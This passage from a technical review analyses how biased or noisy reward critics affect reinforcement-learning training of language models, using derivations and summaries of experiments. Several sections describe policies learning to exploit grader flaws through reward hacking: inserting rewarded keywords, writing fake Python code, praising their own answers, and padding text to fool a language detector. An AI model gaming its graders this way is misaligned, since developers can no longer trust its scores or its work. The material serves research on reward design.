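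Raising every score has the same effect as lowering the baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) tested lower baselines in small mazes with several goals of different value, and found that the policies lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck on a poorer goal. *Zero Collapse* (2026) found that reward dropped out of its high range repeatedly without a baseline but much less often with one. The difference was much smaller when the optimiser adjusted its own step size, as most optimisers for language models do.

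Many loops also train on answers that an older version of the policy wrote, and then a constant lean changes even the average update. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the weights for pass-or-fail rewards. If a share p of the answers passes and the baseline is p + δ, each success has weight 1 − p − δ and each failure has weight −(p + δ). A critic that is harsh by δ has the same effect if the baseline doesn't move with it, so the policy learns less from successes and more from failures.

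The opposite shift, from a lenient critic, keeps the policy closer to its old behaviour. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this shift amounts to adding some plain imitation of the older policy's answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that a negative baseline acts like a mild anchor penalty in its algorithm. In the mazes, by contrast, a lower baseline made policies commit too early, so the effect of a constant lean depends on the algorithm. A baseline computed from the same group's scores prevents all of these effects because it shifts with the critic's scores.

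The constant can also change how much each prompt counts. Shu and colleagues study a method that fine-tunes a policy on stored answers and weights each answer by exp(r/β). If the critic scores every answer to one prompt too high by c, the preferred answers stay the same, but the prompt's total weight grows by a factor of exp(c/β). If the critic scores every answer on one topic too high by β, that topic counts about 2.7 times as much as it should. Shu and colleagues avoid this by dividing each weight by the average weight for its prompt.

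### Sums and products with other rewards

Designers often add a critic's score to other rewards, such as points for correct formatting or for passing a test. A constant error in one term of the sum still cancels. But if the critic saturates, its term no longer separates the answers, and the other terms alone decide the ranking. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that the terms that vary most can dominate a summed reward, whatever weights the designer intended. A lenient critic can therefore lose its influence over a run even though its weight never changes.

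*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward term separately before adding them, so that a term with large swings doesn't dominate the total. This can't recover distinctions that a fully saturated critic missed. If the critic is nearly saturated, separate normalisation also magnifies its few remaining differences, as in the group with seven 5s and a 4.

Han and colleagues examined a saturated judge in a reward that multiplies two terms. They trained a planner, a model that writes out the reasoning for a task, and a second, frozen model then wrote a program from that reasoning. Half of the reward came from whether the program passed its tests. The other half was a judge's score for the reasoning multiplied by the *uplift*, which is how much the reasoning raised the second model's chance of success. If the judge gives the same score c to every piece of reasoning in a group, the expected reward is

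0.5 (1 + c) q − 0.5 c q₀

where q is the chance of success with the reasoning and q₀ the chance without it. The last term is the same for the whole group and cancels. The factor 0.5 (1 + c) is positive, so it can't change the order. The planner therefore gets the same ranking as from the tests alone, whether the judge gives everything 0.2 or everything 1.

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged samples using a written rubric and gave the top score to 573 of the 600 that were logged. The trained planner averaged 51.5% across four programming benchmarks, close to the 52.3% of a planner trained on the tests alone. The average rose to 54.9% when the prompted judge was replaced with a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained to tell sound reasoning from copies with planted errors. That reward model was probably also better at spotting errors, so avoiding saturation may not explain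 the whole gain.

A constant lean can also change the ranking when the judge's scores do vary, because the reward multiplies the score by the uplift. The part of the reward that differs between two pieces of reasoning is proportional to (1 + judge's score) × uplift. Suppose one piece deserves a score of 0.9 and has an uplift of 0.4, and another deserves 0.5 and has an uplift of 0.5. The products are 0.76 and 0.75, so the better reasoning ranks higher. If the judge is lenient by 0.2 and can't score above 1, the products become 0.80 and 0.85, and the worse reasoning ranks higher.

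### How a feature-dependent lean compounds

A lean towards answers with a particular feature doesn't cancel out, because it changes the difference in score between answers with the feature and answers without it. How far the lean can shift the policy depends largely on whether the anchor stays fixed or moves to the latest policy each round, as in the iterative version of GRPO. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats this choice as a setting that controls how strongly the penalty constrains the policy.

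Shu and colleagues work out the effect of a moving anchor exactly. Each round multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(r/β), apart from the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After K rounds,

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp(K r(y)/β)

which is the policy that a single round would produce with a penalty of β/K. Ten rounds with a reset anchor therefore have the same optimum as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

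Now suppose that the critic adds a bonus b to any answer with some feature, and that answers with and without the feature are equally good. The odds of the feature, meaning its share divided by the share of answers without it, then grow by the same factor each round:

odds after K rounds = starting odds × exp(K b/β)

Suppose a feature appears in 1% of answers and earns a bonus of 0.5β. The starting odds are 1 to 99. Ten rounds multiply them by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the odds to about 1.5 and the share to 60%. With a fixed anchor, the odds grow only once, by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the optimal share is 1.6% in every round. The last column shows how much the critic overrates the policy's answers on average.

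| Round | Share, fixed anchor | Share, anchor reset each round | Average overrating, anchor reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.005β |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.013β |
| 4 | 1.6% | 6.9% | 0.035β |
| 6 | 1.6% | 16.9% | 0.084β |
| 8 | 1.6% | 35.5% | 0.178β |
| 10 | 1.6% | 60.0% | 0.300β |

The critic never changes in this example, but its average error grows sixtyfold because the policy produces more of the answers that the critic overrates. This growth is easy to miss at first, since those answers are still under 3% of the total after two rounds. Even a small bonus can cause it. If β is 0.05, a bonus of 0.5β is only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic that scores in steps of 0.25 would give this bonus on average if it scored one in ten answers with the feature one step too high. Rare habits of wording, such as the creature words in ChatGPT that a later section covers, could spread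 this way.

A harsh lean also compounds. With a penalty of 0.5β, a feature that starts in half of all answers appears in 0.7% of them after ten rounds. A level shift doesn't compound because it cancels in every round.

The true reward can slow or stop the growth. If answers with the feature are worse by d, the odds grow by exp((b − d)/β) per round, so the feature spreads only if the bonus is larger than the loss in quality. With a bonus of 0.5β and a loss of 0.3β, the share reaches about 7% after ten rounds instead of 60%. If the loss is more than 0.5β, the share shrinks even though the critic still overrates the feature. A lean therefore most easily spreads features that barely affect quality. The feature must also appear at least sometimes in the starting policy's answers, since a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied.

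These calculations assume that every round reaches its exact optimum, which real training doesn't do. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the source of truth so they could measure the true reward exactly. Resetting the anchor raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary for three of four policies, for instance from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B. For the fourth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the share fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. Weakening the penalty instead should have the same optimum, but it did not match the gain from resets.

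Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the long training between resets, which seemed to move the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. But on a second task, following general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed anchor for one of three model sizes and worse for the other two. Both experiments measured overall quality, not the spread of any one feature, so they show that resetting the anchor can improve a policy overall, but not whether small leans compounded.

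## Random false positives and false negatives in the reward

Many training loops reduce the critic's judgment to a pass or a fail. The simplest faulty critic makes its mistakes at random. It approves each good answer with one probability and each bad answer with another, regardless of what else the answers contain. Rad and colleagues analyzed training under such a critic and found that, as long as it approves good answers more often than bad ones, training pushes the policy towards good answers, and the errors mainly slow training down.

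### How the share of bad answers changes

Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are bad. The grader approves a share g of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones, so its Youden's index is J = g − f. The share of all answers that pass is

q = g(1 − p) + f p = g − J p

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the mean, q, and divides by σ. In a large group, the average advantages are therefore

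good answers: (g − q)/σ = J p/σ

bad answers: (f − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The difference between the two is the *advantage gap*, J/σ.

To see how this gap changes p, write p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training adjusts. A policy-gradient step multiplies each answer's advantage by the effect of z on the logarithm of that answer's probability, then averages over the answers. The effect is 1 − p for a bad answer and −p for a good one. Since a share p of the answers is bad and a share 1 − p is good, the average is

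p(1 − p) × (−J(1 − p)/σ) − (1 − p)p × (J p/σ) = −p(1 − p) J/σ

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η, the share of bad answers therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η J p²(1 − p)²/σ(p)

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. Bad answers die out if J is positive. If J is negative, the grader approves bad answers more often than good ones, so they take over. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and p has no tendency to move either way.

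The size of J determines how fast the policy improves. Training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one to reduce the share of bad answers from 90% to 10%. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", because both graders eventually lead to the same result.

The equation also shows that this kind of training can only make an answer more common if the policy already writes it sometimes. If the policy never writes a good answer to a prompt, p is 1, so the factor (1 − p)² is zero and nothing changes, however accurate the grader is. Training can also reduce variety. When the analysis allows for several kinds of good answer, the kind that was most common at the start crowds out the others.

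The judges in the earlier table had a J between 0.24 and 0.87, so all of them would train a policy in the right direction if their errors were random. Qwen3-VL-30B might be an exception on the hard computer-use runs, where it approved nearly every failure and its J was at most 0.015. J can also fall during training. In the earlier audit example, it drops from 0.63 to 0.12, so the policy would keep improving, but at roughly a fifth of its original speed.

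### Two graders with the same J and opposite leans

J doesn't measure whether a grader is harsh or lenient, but this affects the pass rate, which in turn affects σ. Suppose a harsh grader approves half of the good answers and none of the bad ones, while a lenient grader approves all of the good answers and half of the bad ones. Both have a J of 0.5. The table gives an illustrative calculation for three stages of training. The last column shows how often eight independent verdicts on one prompt all agree.

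| Share of bad answers | Grader | Pass rate | Advantage gap | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Harsh | 5% | 2.29 | 66% |
| 90% | Lenient | 55% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 50% | Harsh | 25% | 1.15 | 10% |
| 50% | Lenient | 75% | 1.15 | 10% |
| 10% | Harsh | 45% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10% | Lenient | 95% | 2.29 | 66% |

When 90% of the answers are bad, the harsh grader's approvals are rare but always correct. The lenient grader approves more than half of the answers, and only 18% of those are good, so it mostly reinforces bad answers. Once only 10% of the answers are bad, the lenient grader's rejections are rare and always correct, whereas 82% of the answers the harsh grader rejects are good.

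The equation gives both graders exactly the same training time to get from 90% bad answers to 10%. Training is faster with the harsh grader over the first half of that range and with the lenient one over the second. Getting from 10% to 1% takes nearly five times as long with the harsh grader as with the lenient one. This matches a general result in Rad and colleagues. Late in training, the share of bad answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader never rejects a good answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

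Real groups are small, however, which removes most of the difference. At 90% bad, the harsh grader rejects all eight answers with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. It still learns a good deal from the remaining third, so the harsh grader stays ahead, but its lead falls from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.3. The lenient grader's late lead also falls, from nearly five to about 1.4. With only two answers per group, the policy would learn equally fast with either grader at every stage. If the errors are random and J is the same for both graders, a developer using groups of eight therefore has less reason to prefer one grader over the other than the equation for large groups suggests.

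### The code-generation experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They sampled eight answers per problem and used no anchor penalty. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which they flipped at random, separately for each answer. They ran every setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. The scores below are the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt.

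| J | Good answers rejected | Bad answers approved | Problems solved | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of training follows the sign of J, as predicted. The graders in the last two rows differ only in whether they approve 50% or 60% of bad answers. Yet training with the 60% grader, which is only slightly worse than chance, destroyed nearly all of the model's ability within two passes through the data.

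The evidence that noise slows learning without changing its end point ("rate, not fate") is weaker. Accuracy was still lower with the noisier graders when training stopped, which could mean either that learning was slower or that its end point was lower. Either way, a developer with a fixed budget gets a less accurate model.

At J = 0.3, the harsh grader trained the better policy, 16.0% against 14.6%. Early training explains this difference better than the late-training result that Rad and colleagues connect it with, since their result favours the lenient grader, which never rejects a good answer. The untrained model solved only about 13% of the problems, so most of its answers were bad, and in that range the equation favours the harsh grader. If early training is the explanation, the ranking might reverse for a policy that starts out strong. In an experiment with self-rewarding models, described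 later, over-rewarding was also the more harmful error. Still, the comparison between the harsh and lenient graders covers one model at one value of J, and the difference is 1.4 points.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model under 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but as they point out, the results can't show which kind of error is worse. They decided at random, once per group of answers, whether each kind of error would occur. If only one kind occurs, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group. If both occur, every verdict is reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chances of these outcomes. The best score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped, but each setting had only one random seed.

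### Flipping whole questions or single answers

Other experiments flip good and bad verdicts at the same rate, which makes J equal to 1 minus twice that rate. J is 0.2 when 40% of verdicts are flipped and zero when 50% are. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with such flips. When 40% of verdicts were flipped, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when 50% were flipped.

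The equation predicts the failure at 50%, but the run at 40% did better than predicted. Its J of 0.2 should make learning about five times slower, yet it levelled off within the same 150 steps as the other runs.

Part of the explanation may be that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards of whole questions. When a question's rewards flip, all of its answers get the opposite reward. In GRPO this exactly reverses every advantage in the group, as Plesner and colleagues show. If the flip rate is e, the average advantage is then

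(1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A

where A is the correct advantage. Each group still separates good answers from bad ones, sometimes with the wrong sign, and the correct sign wins on average as long as e is below one half. (Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer with the prediction of a value model, so the result carries over only roughly.)

Flipping the verdicts on individual answers gives equally good answers different rewards. Suppose all sixteen answers to a problem are correct. If the grader flips every verdict, all the answers fail and the group doesn't change the policy. If it instead flips each verdict independently with a probability of 10%, at least one correct answer gets the wrong verdict in about 81% of such groups, and the policy learns to avoid any answer marked wrong. Groups with only correct answers become more common as the policy improves.

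Lv and colleagues expected that flipping the rewards of single answers would do little harm beyond slowing training, so they didn't test it. Plesner and colleagues tested it with a flip rate of 10% and sixteen answers per problem. They trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on simple Python problems and scored them mainly by the share of unit tests passed.

| Errors at a 10% rate | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
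|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests flipped for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test flipped for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests flipped for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test flipped for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors in single answers lowered performance by about 3 to 5 points, and errors shared by the whole group of answers lowered it by at most 1.4. Several of these settings had only one or two runs, but errors in single answers did more harm in both models. An LLM judge that marks each answer separately can make either kind of error. It may misjudge the whole group if it misunderstands the question, and it will misjudge single answers if its verdicts vary from one call to the next.

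Training also tolerates whole-group flips only up to a point. The late scores of Qwen3 8B stayed within about 1 point of the clean run up to a flip rate of 20% and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40%, its best score was 8 points lower. The test set has only 90 problems and the confidence intervals are several points wide, so losses at the lower rates may be larger than measured. At 50%, where J is zero, the model still improved from 0.487 to a best score of 0.599. The flips did not affect a fixed penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn the format.

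### Why some policies tolerate noise and others collapse

Lv and colleagues got a very different result when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same algorithm and the same kind of flips. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at 30% flips, although J is 0.4 there and the equation predicts slower learning. They attribute this to the model's weak reasoning, since it also did much worse than Qwen with clean rewards.

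The equation allows for such a collapse because it describes only the average update. Rad and colleagues note that a finite number of samples adds random variation around this average, and that smaller groups add more. Lv and colleagues used only four answers per question. A policy that rarely succeeds gets little correct signal to counter this variation, and if the variation stops it from succeeding at all, it has nothing left to learn from. This explanation of the Llama run is plausible but untested.

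Qwen's tolerance of noise may reflect properties of Qwen more than the general effect of noise. When Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to", Qwen2.5-7B still reached 70.2% on MATH-500 before its answers grew too long and its accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards, which have J = 0 and should produce no gain, raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

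One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards produced large gains, while random or wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable ones. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains from random rewards unsettled, because other researchers attribute them to the training algorithm or the strength of the model. In any case, a rise from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a policy can learn mathematics from a grader that is wrong 40% of the time.

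Results were less favorable with real reward models. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by about 25%. The reward models' errors weren't random, and the least accurate model's scores were also closer together, so accuracy may not be the only cause of these differences.

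### When an anchor penalty lowers the end point

The "rate, not fate" result, that random reward errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, holds only without an anchor penalty. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the anchor's share of bad answers, and the policy settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. A smaller J weakens that push, so the policy settles closer to the anchor, and training for longer doesn't move it further away.

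*Noise-corrected GRPO* proves this for training in rounds with a fixed anchor. If the anchor answers correctly with probability s₀, and each round reaches its exact optimum, the odds of a correct answer after a round are

s₀/(1 − s₀) × exp(J/(βσ))

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the round before. With any J between 0 and 1, the policy ends up better than the anchor but worse than it would have been with a perfect grader.

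The size of the loss depends on β. Suppose the anchor is right 30% of the time and the grader misjudges 25% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, so J is 0.5. With β = 1, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 54%, while a perfect grader would bring the policy close to 100%. With β = 0.1, even the noisy grader brings it above 99.9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a weak penalty alone can't explain a large loss.

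Losses in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO* ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs combined a penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data and left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. Rad, Plesner and Lv and their colleagues all trained without a penalty, which may be one reason most of their runs look more tolerant of noise.

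## Errors the policy can learn to trigger or avoid

A critic's error rate can change during training if its errors depend on a property of the response, as the stock phrase example showed. A critic that rarely errs at the start can therefore err constantly by the end.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers are right, and that the critic approves all of these plus a tenth of the wrong ones, so 28% of answers pass. If the wrong approvals are random, the equation in the last section predicts that training will eventually remove the wrong answers. Now suppose instead that the critic approves wrong answers only when they contain a certain phrase, which a tenth of them do. These answers get the same reward as right ones. With a negligible anchor penalty, training removes everything that fails and leaves the passing answers in their original proportions. The policy ends up right 20/28, or 71%,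 of the time. Every remaining wrong answer contains the phrase, so the critic's false positive rate has risen from 10% to 100%.

The same calculation gives a better result for a harsh critic. If the critic rejects all wrong answers, and also rejects 99% of the right ones because they are in English, only 0.2% of answers pass, but all of them are right. If the policy produces enough passing answers to learn from, it ends up 100% right and stops answering in English.

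None of this requires the policy to have information about the flaw. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests checkers for such faults before training, points out that repeated reward feedback is enough. The calculation treats each answer separately, but a neural network that learns a habit on one prompt tends to carry it to others, so real training can end well above or well below 71%.

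### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues measured these effects in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained two base models (models without instruction tuning), one Qwen and one OLMo, with a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps and covered 32,000 questions, with four answers per question. They set the difficulty so that both models answered about 20% of questions correctly before training and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. They then planted one kind of error in the checker and tested the trained models on 500 new questions.

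| Error in the critic | Qwen, right answers | OLMo, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
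| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Errors led to four outcomes across all the experiments. Some had almost no effect. Some caused a *delay*, in which the policy improved more slowly. Others caused a *plateau*, in which the true reward levelled off well below its usual value while the critic's approvals continued to increase, or a *collapse*, in which the true reward fell towards zero.

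The harsh errors caused delays at worst, while the lenient errors that depended on the response caused plateaus or collapses. The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. In some of the OLMo runs, though, the harsh errors may have done more than cause delays. Random rejections left that model 13.5 points behind when training stopped, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up.

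### Harsh errors and how policies avoid them

The formula layout in the table is written in LaTeX, the typesetting code models often use for mathematics. A policy can adopt or drop the layout without changing its arithmetic, so a critic that rejects the wrong layout mostly wastes time.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a harsher critic, which rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the false negative rate fell quickly. OLMo instead added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the layout rule. Their accuracy doesn't reflect the switch to Chinese or the repetitive padding, which are problems beyond the delay if the designer wants readable English.

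The policy can learn to avoid a critic's error only if something in the response triggers it. If a critic rejects every answer to questions from some domain, the policy can't do anything to pass, because it doesn't choose the questions. All the answers in each group get the same score, so training on that domain achieves nothing. A critic that approves everything in a domain has the same effect.

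Wrong rejections by ordinary checking programs fall between these cases. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular programs for checking mathematics, which recognised 86% of right answers on average. The share was lower for answers from stronger models, which solve more of the complicated questions whose answers the programs handle badly. Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with one of these programs, and again with a small language model rechecking the answers the program rejected. The average score on six mathematics tests was 55.0 with the program alone and 57.3 with the recheck, and longer training didn't close the gap. *TinyV* found that wrong rejections reduced learning most early in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, they also lowered the final score in that study from 54.5 to 51.8.

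These losses lasted longer than a simple delay, probably because no single format satisfies the checker on every question. A checker may expect "3 hours" and reject "180 minutes" on one question, then expect minutes on the next. The rejections depend partly on the question, as in the domain example. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tested whether natural errors cluster by question in this way. Gupta and Joshi report that it found a correlation of 0.53 among the errors on eight answers to the same question, where 0 would mean no clustering. Some of this correlation may reflect how hard each question is.

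### Lenient errors: near misses and keywords

A critic that accepts near misses stops rewarding precision once the policy's answers are close enough. In the arithmetic task, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% as the models learned to give answers within the accepted range, and accuracy levelled off.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. This critic made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet it trained worse policies, especially for OLMo. If the true answer is 100 and the critic accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest number to aim for is 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest number is about 105, so the critic consistently pushes the policy away from the true answer.

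The two keyword critics also had different effects. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Since every such answer passed, the critic no longer rewarded further improvement. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, which nobody ran, and followed it with an invented result.

With 16 attempts at each question, the "Certainly" Qwen model found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of questions, almost the same as the 91.0% after clean training. The plateau had therefore mostly made Qwen less reliable. The "python" model found the right answer at least once on only 4.0% of questions, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model, so the collapse had destroyed an ability Qwen already had.

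A trigger also has to work reliably. When the critic approved "python" answers only 80% of the time, the models improved late but didn't collapse. At 50%, they stopped using the trick, and training was close to normal. A right answer passes every time, so once the policy can do the sums, a trick that works half the time earns less reward. This matters for language-model judges, whose biases often vary from one call to the next. Triggers that are hard to produce have a similarly limited effect. Critics that approved any answer of a certain length mostly caused only delays, because the models couldn't hit that length consistently.

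The effect of a critic's errors also depends on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the critic that ruined the base model did not harm it. But the same model collapsed under most of the critics that rewarded near misses. It could already get close to the right answer, and exact answers earned it little extra reward. Auditing the critic alone would not have predicted either result.

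### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To find out which triggers do damage, Egashira and colleagues compared how common a phrase was before training with how well it went along with correct answers. They measured the second property by the phrase's *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain it:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

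Here S_t is the set of answers containing phrase t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect grader would give. Suppose 20% of all answers are right. With group normalisation, a right answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of the answers containing a phrase are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only 15% are right, it is −0.125.

The researchers took 10,240 answers from the base model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a critic that approved any answer containing that phrase.

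| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct answers, even if it starts out fairly rare. Once it is in nearly every answer, the critic passes everything and the true reward levels off. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage dies out if it starts out rare, because the policy learns to answer correctly before the phrase spreads. If it starts out common, the critic reinforces it from the first steps. The "reason step by" model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without giving an answer.

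Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a loss of accuracy that follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. This product is the covariance between using the phrase and the true advantage, so it measures how strongly an accurate critic would push the phrase up or down at the start. It is more useful for sorting phrases by outcome than for ranking them by harm. For the four phrases in the table, the products are about +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017. The two positive values go with plateaus, the small negative one with almost no damage and the larger negative one with collapse.

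The last row also shows that the critic's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how training turns out. At the start, the critic approved only about 13% of wrong answers, the ones that happened to contain "reason step by", yet the policy collapsed. In the earlier experiment, both models ended above 80% accuracy even though the critic approved 50% of wrong answers at random.

### Planted biases in a language-model judge

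Those experiments used arithmetic problems, which have exact answers, and critics that were simple rules. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a language model as the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, and a larger Qwen model scored its answers against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout. The four features and two sets of questions made eight runs.

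The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the point where scores with and without the bonus had diverged and the feature had spread among high-scoring answers. This point ranged from step 68 to step 478. Within each set of questions, exploitation began sooner when the feature had been more strongly associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. This matches the role of conditional advantage in the arithmetic task, though it rests on only three runs per set. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't discover the other two features in time because they were too rare, which would match the role of frequency.

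The policy learned self-praise late, after more than 450 steps in both sets, but self-praise still led to the worst results on the tests closest to the training task. On the health test, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus 36.1. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed the problem.

### Natural errors in a test suite

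Planted errors are convenient to study because one trick exploits them on every question. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether the errors in a real set of checks do similar harm. The checks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred tests per problem, which catch many faulty programs that the original tests miss.

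Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct twice on the same 250 problems, once with the original tests as the reward and once with only the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and how large a difference would count as harm. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 problems that neither had trained on.

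The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. The model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on the new problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. About 15% of the programs that received a reward failed the extra tests, and this share stayed flat throughout training. It also stayed flat in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

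The policy therefore collected the undeserved reward without learning to seek it out. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program. The tests let these errors through, and training didn't make them more common. The leaks were also scattered. On the 77 problems that an audit before training had marked as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. Wrong programs that pass the tests for different problems usually have nothing in common, so unlike a keyword, they give the policy no habit to carry over to new problems.

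Two details weaken this as evidence that natural leniency is harmless. Training added only 2 to 3 points on the new MBPP problems even with the better tests, so a faulty reward had little improvement to spoil. The 1.5-point margin for harm was more than half of that gain. Fewer wrong programs were also rewarded than the number of false positives suggests. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives and confirmed that 48% contained wrong code. Many of the rest came from faults in the extra tests, which sometimes rejected good programs.

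Other natural errors do spread during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to check mathematical answers, which improved its results on a fixed set of examples. When they used this checker as part of the reward, the policy learned to produce patterns that the checker wrongly accepted. Around step 450, the policy's rewards diverged from the reference rewards given by GPT-4o. At its best, this policy averaged 55.6 on the mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 for a policy trained with the same checker before fine-tuning. Some judges also approve empty or formulaic answers, and policies trained against them have ended up writing almost nothing else.

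Like the planted keywords, the harmful errors in these studies let a single response pattern pass on many different questions. Whether the policy can reuse an error seems to matter more than whether people planted it. This would also explain why weak unit tests and weak language-model judges can have similar false positive rates but very different effects on training.

### Evidence from 58 studies

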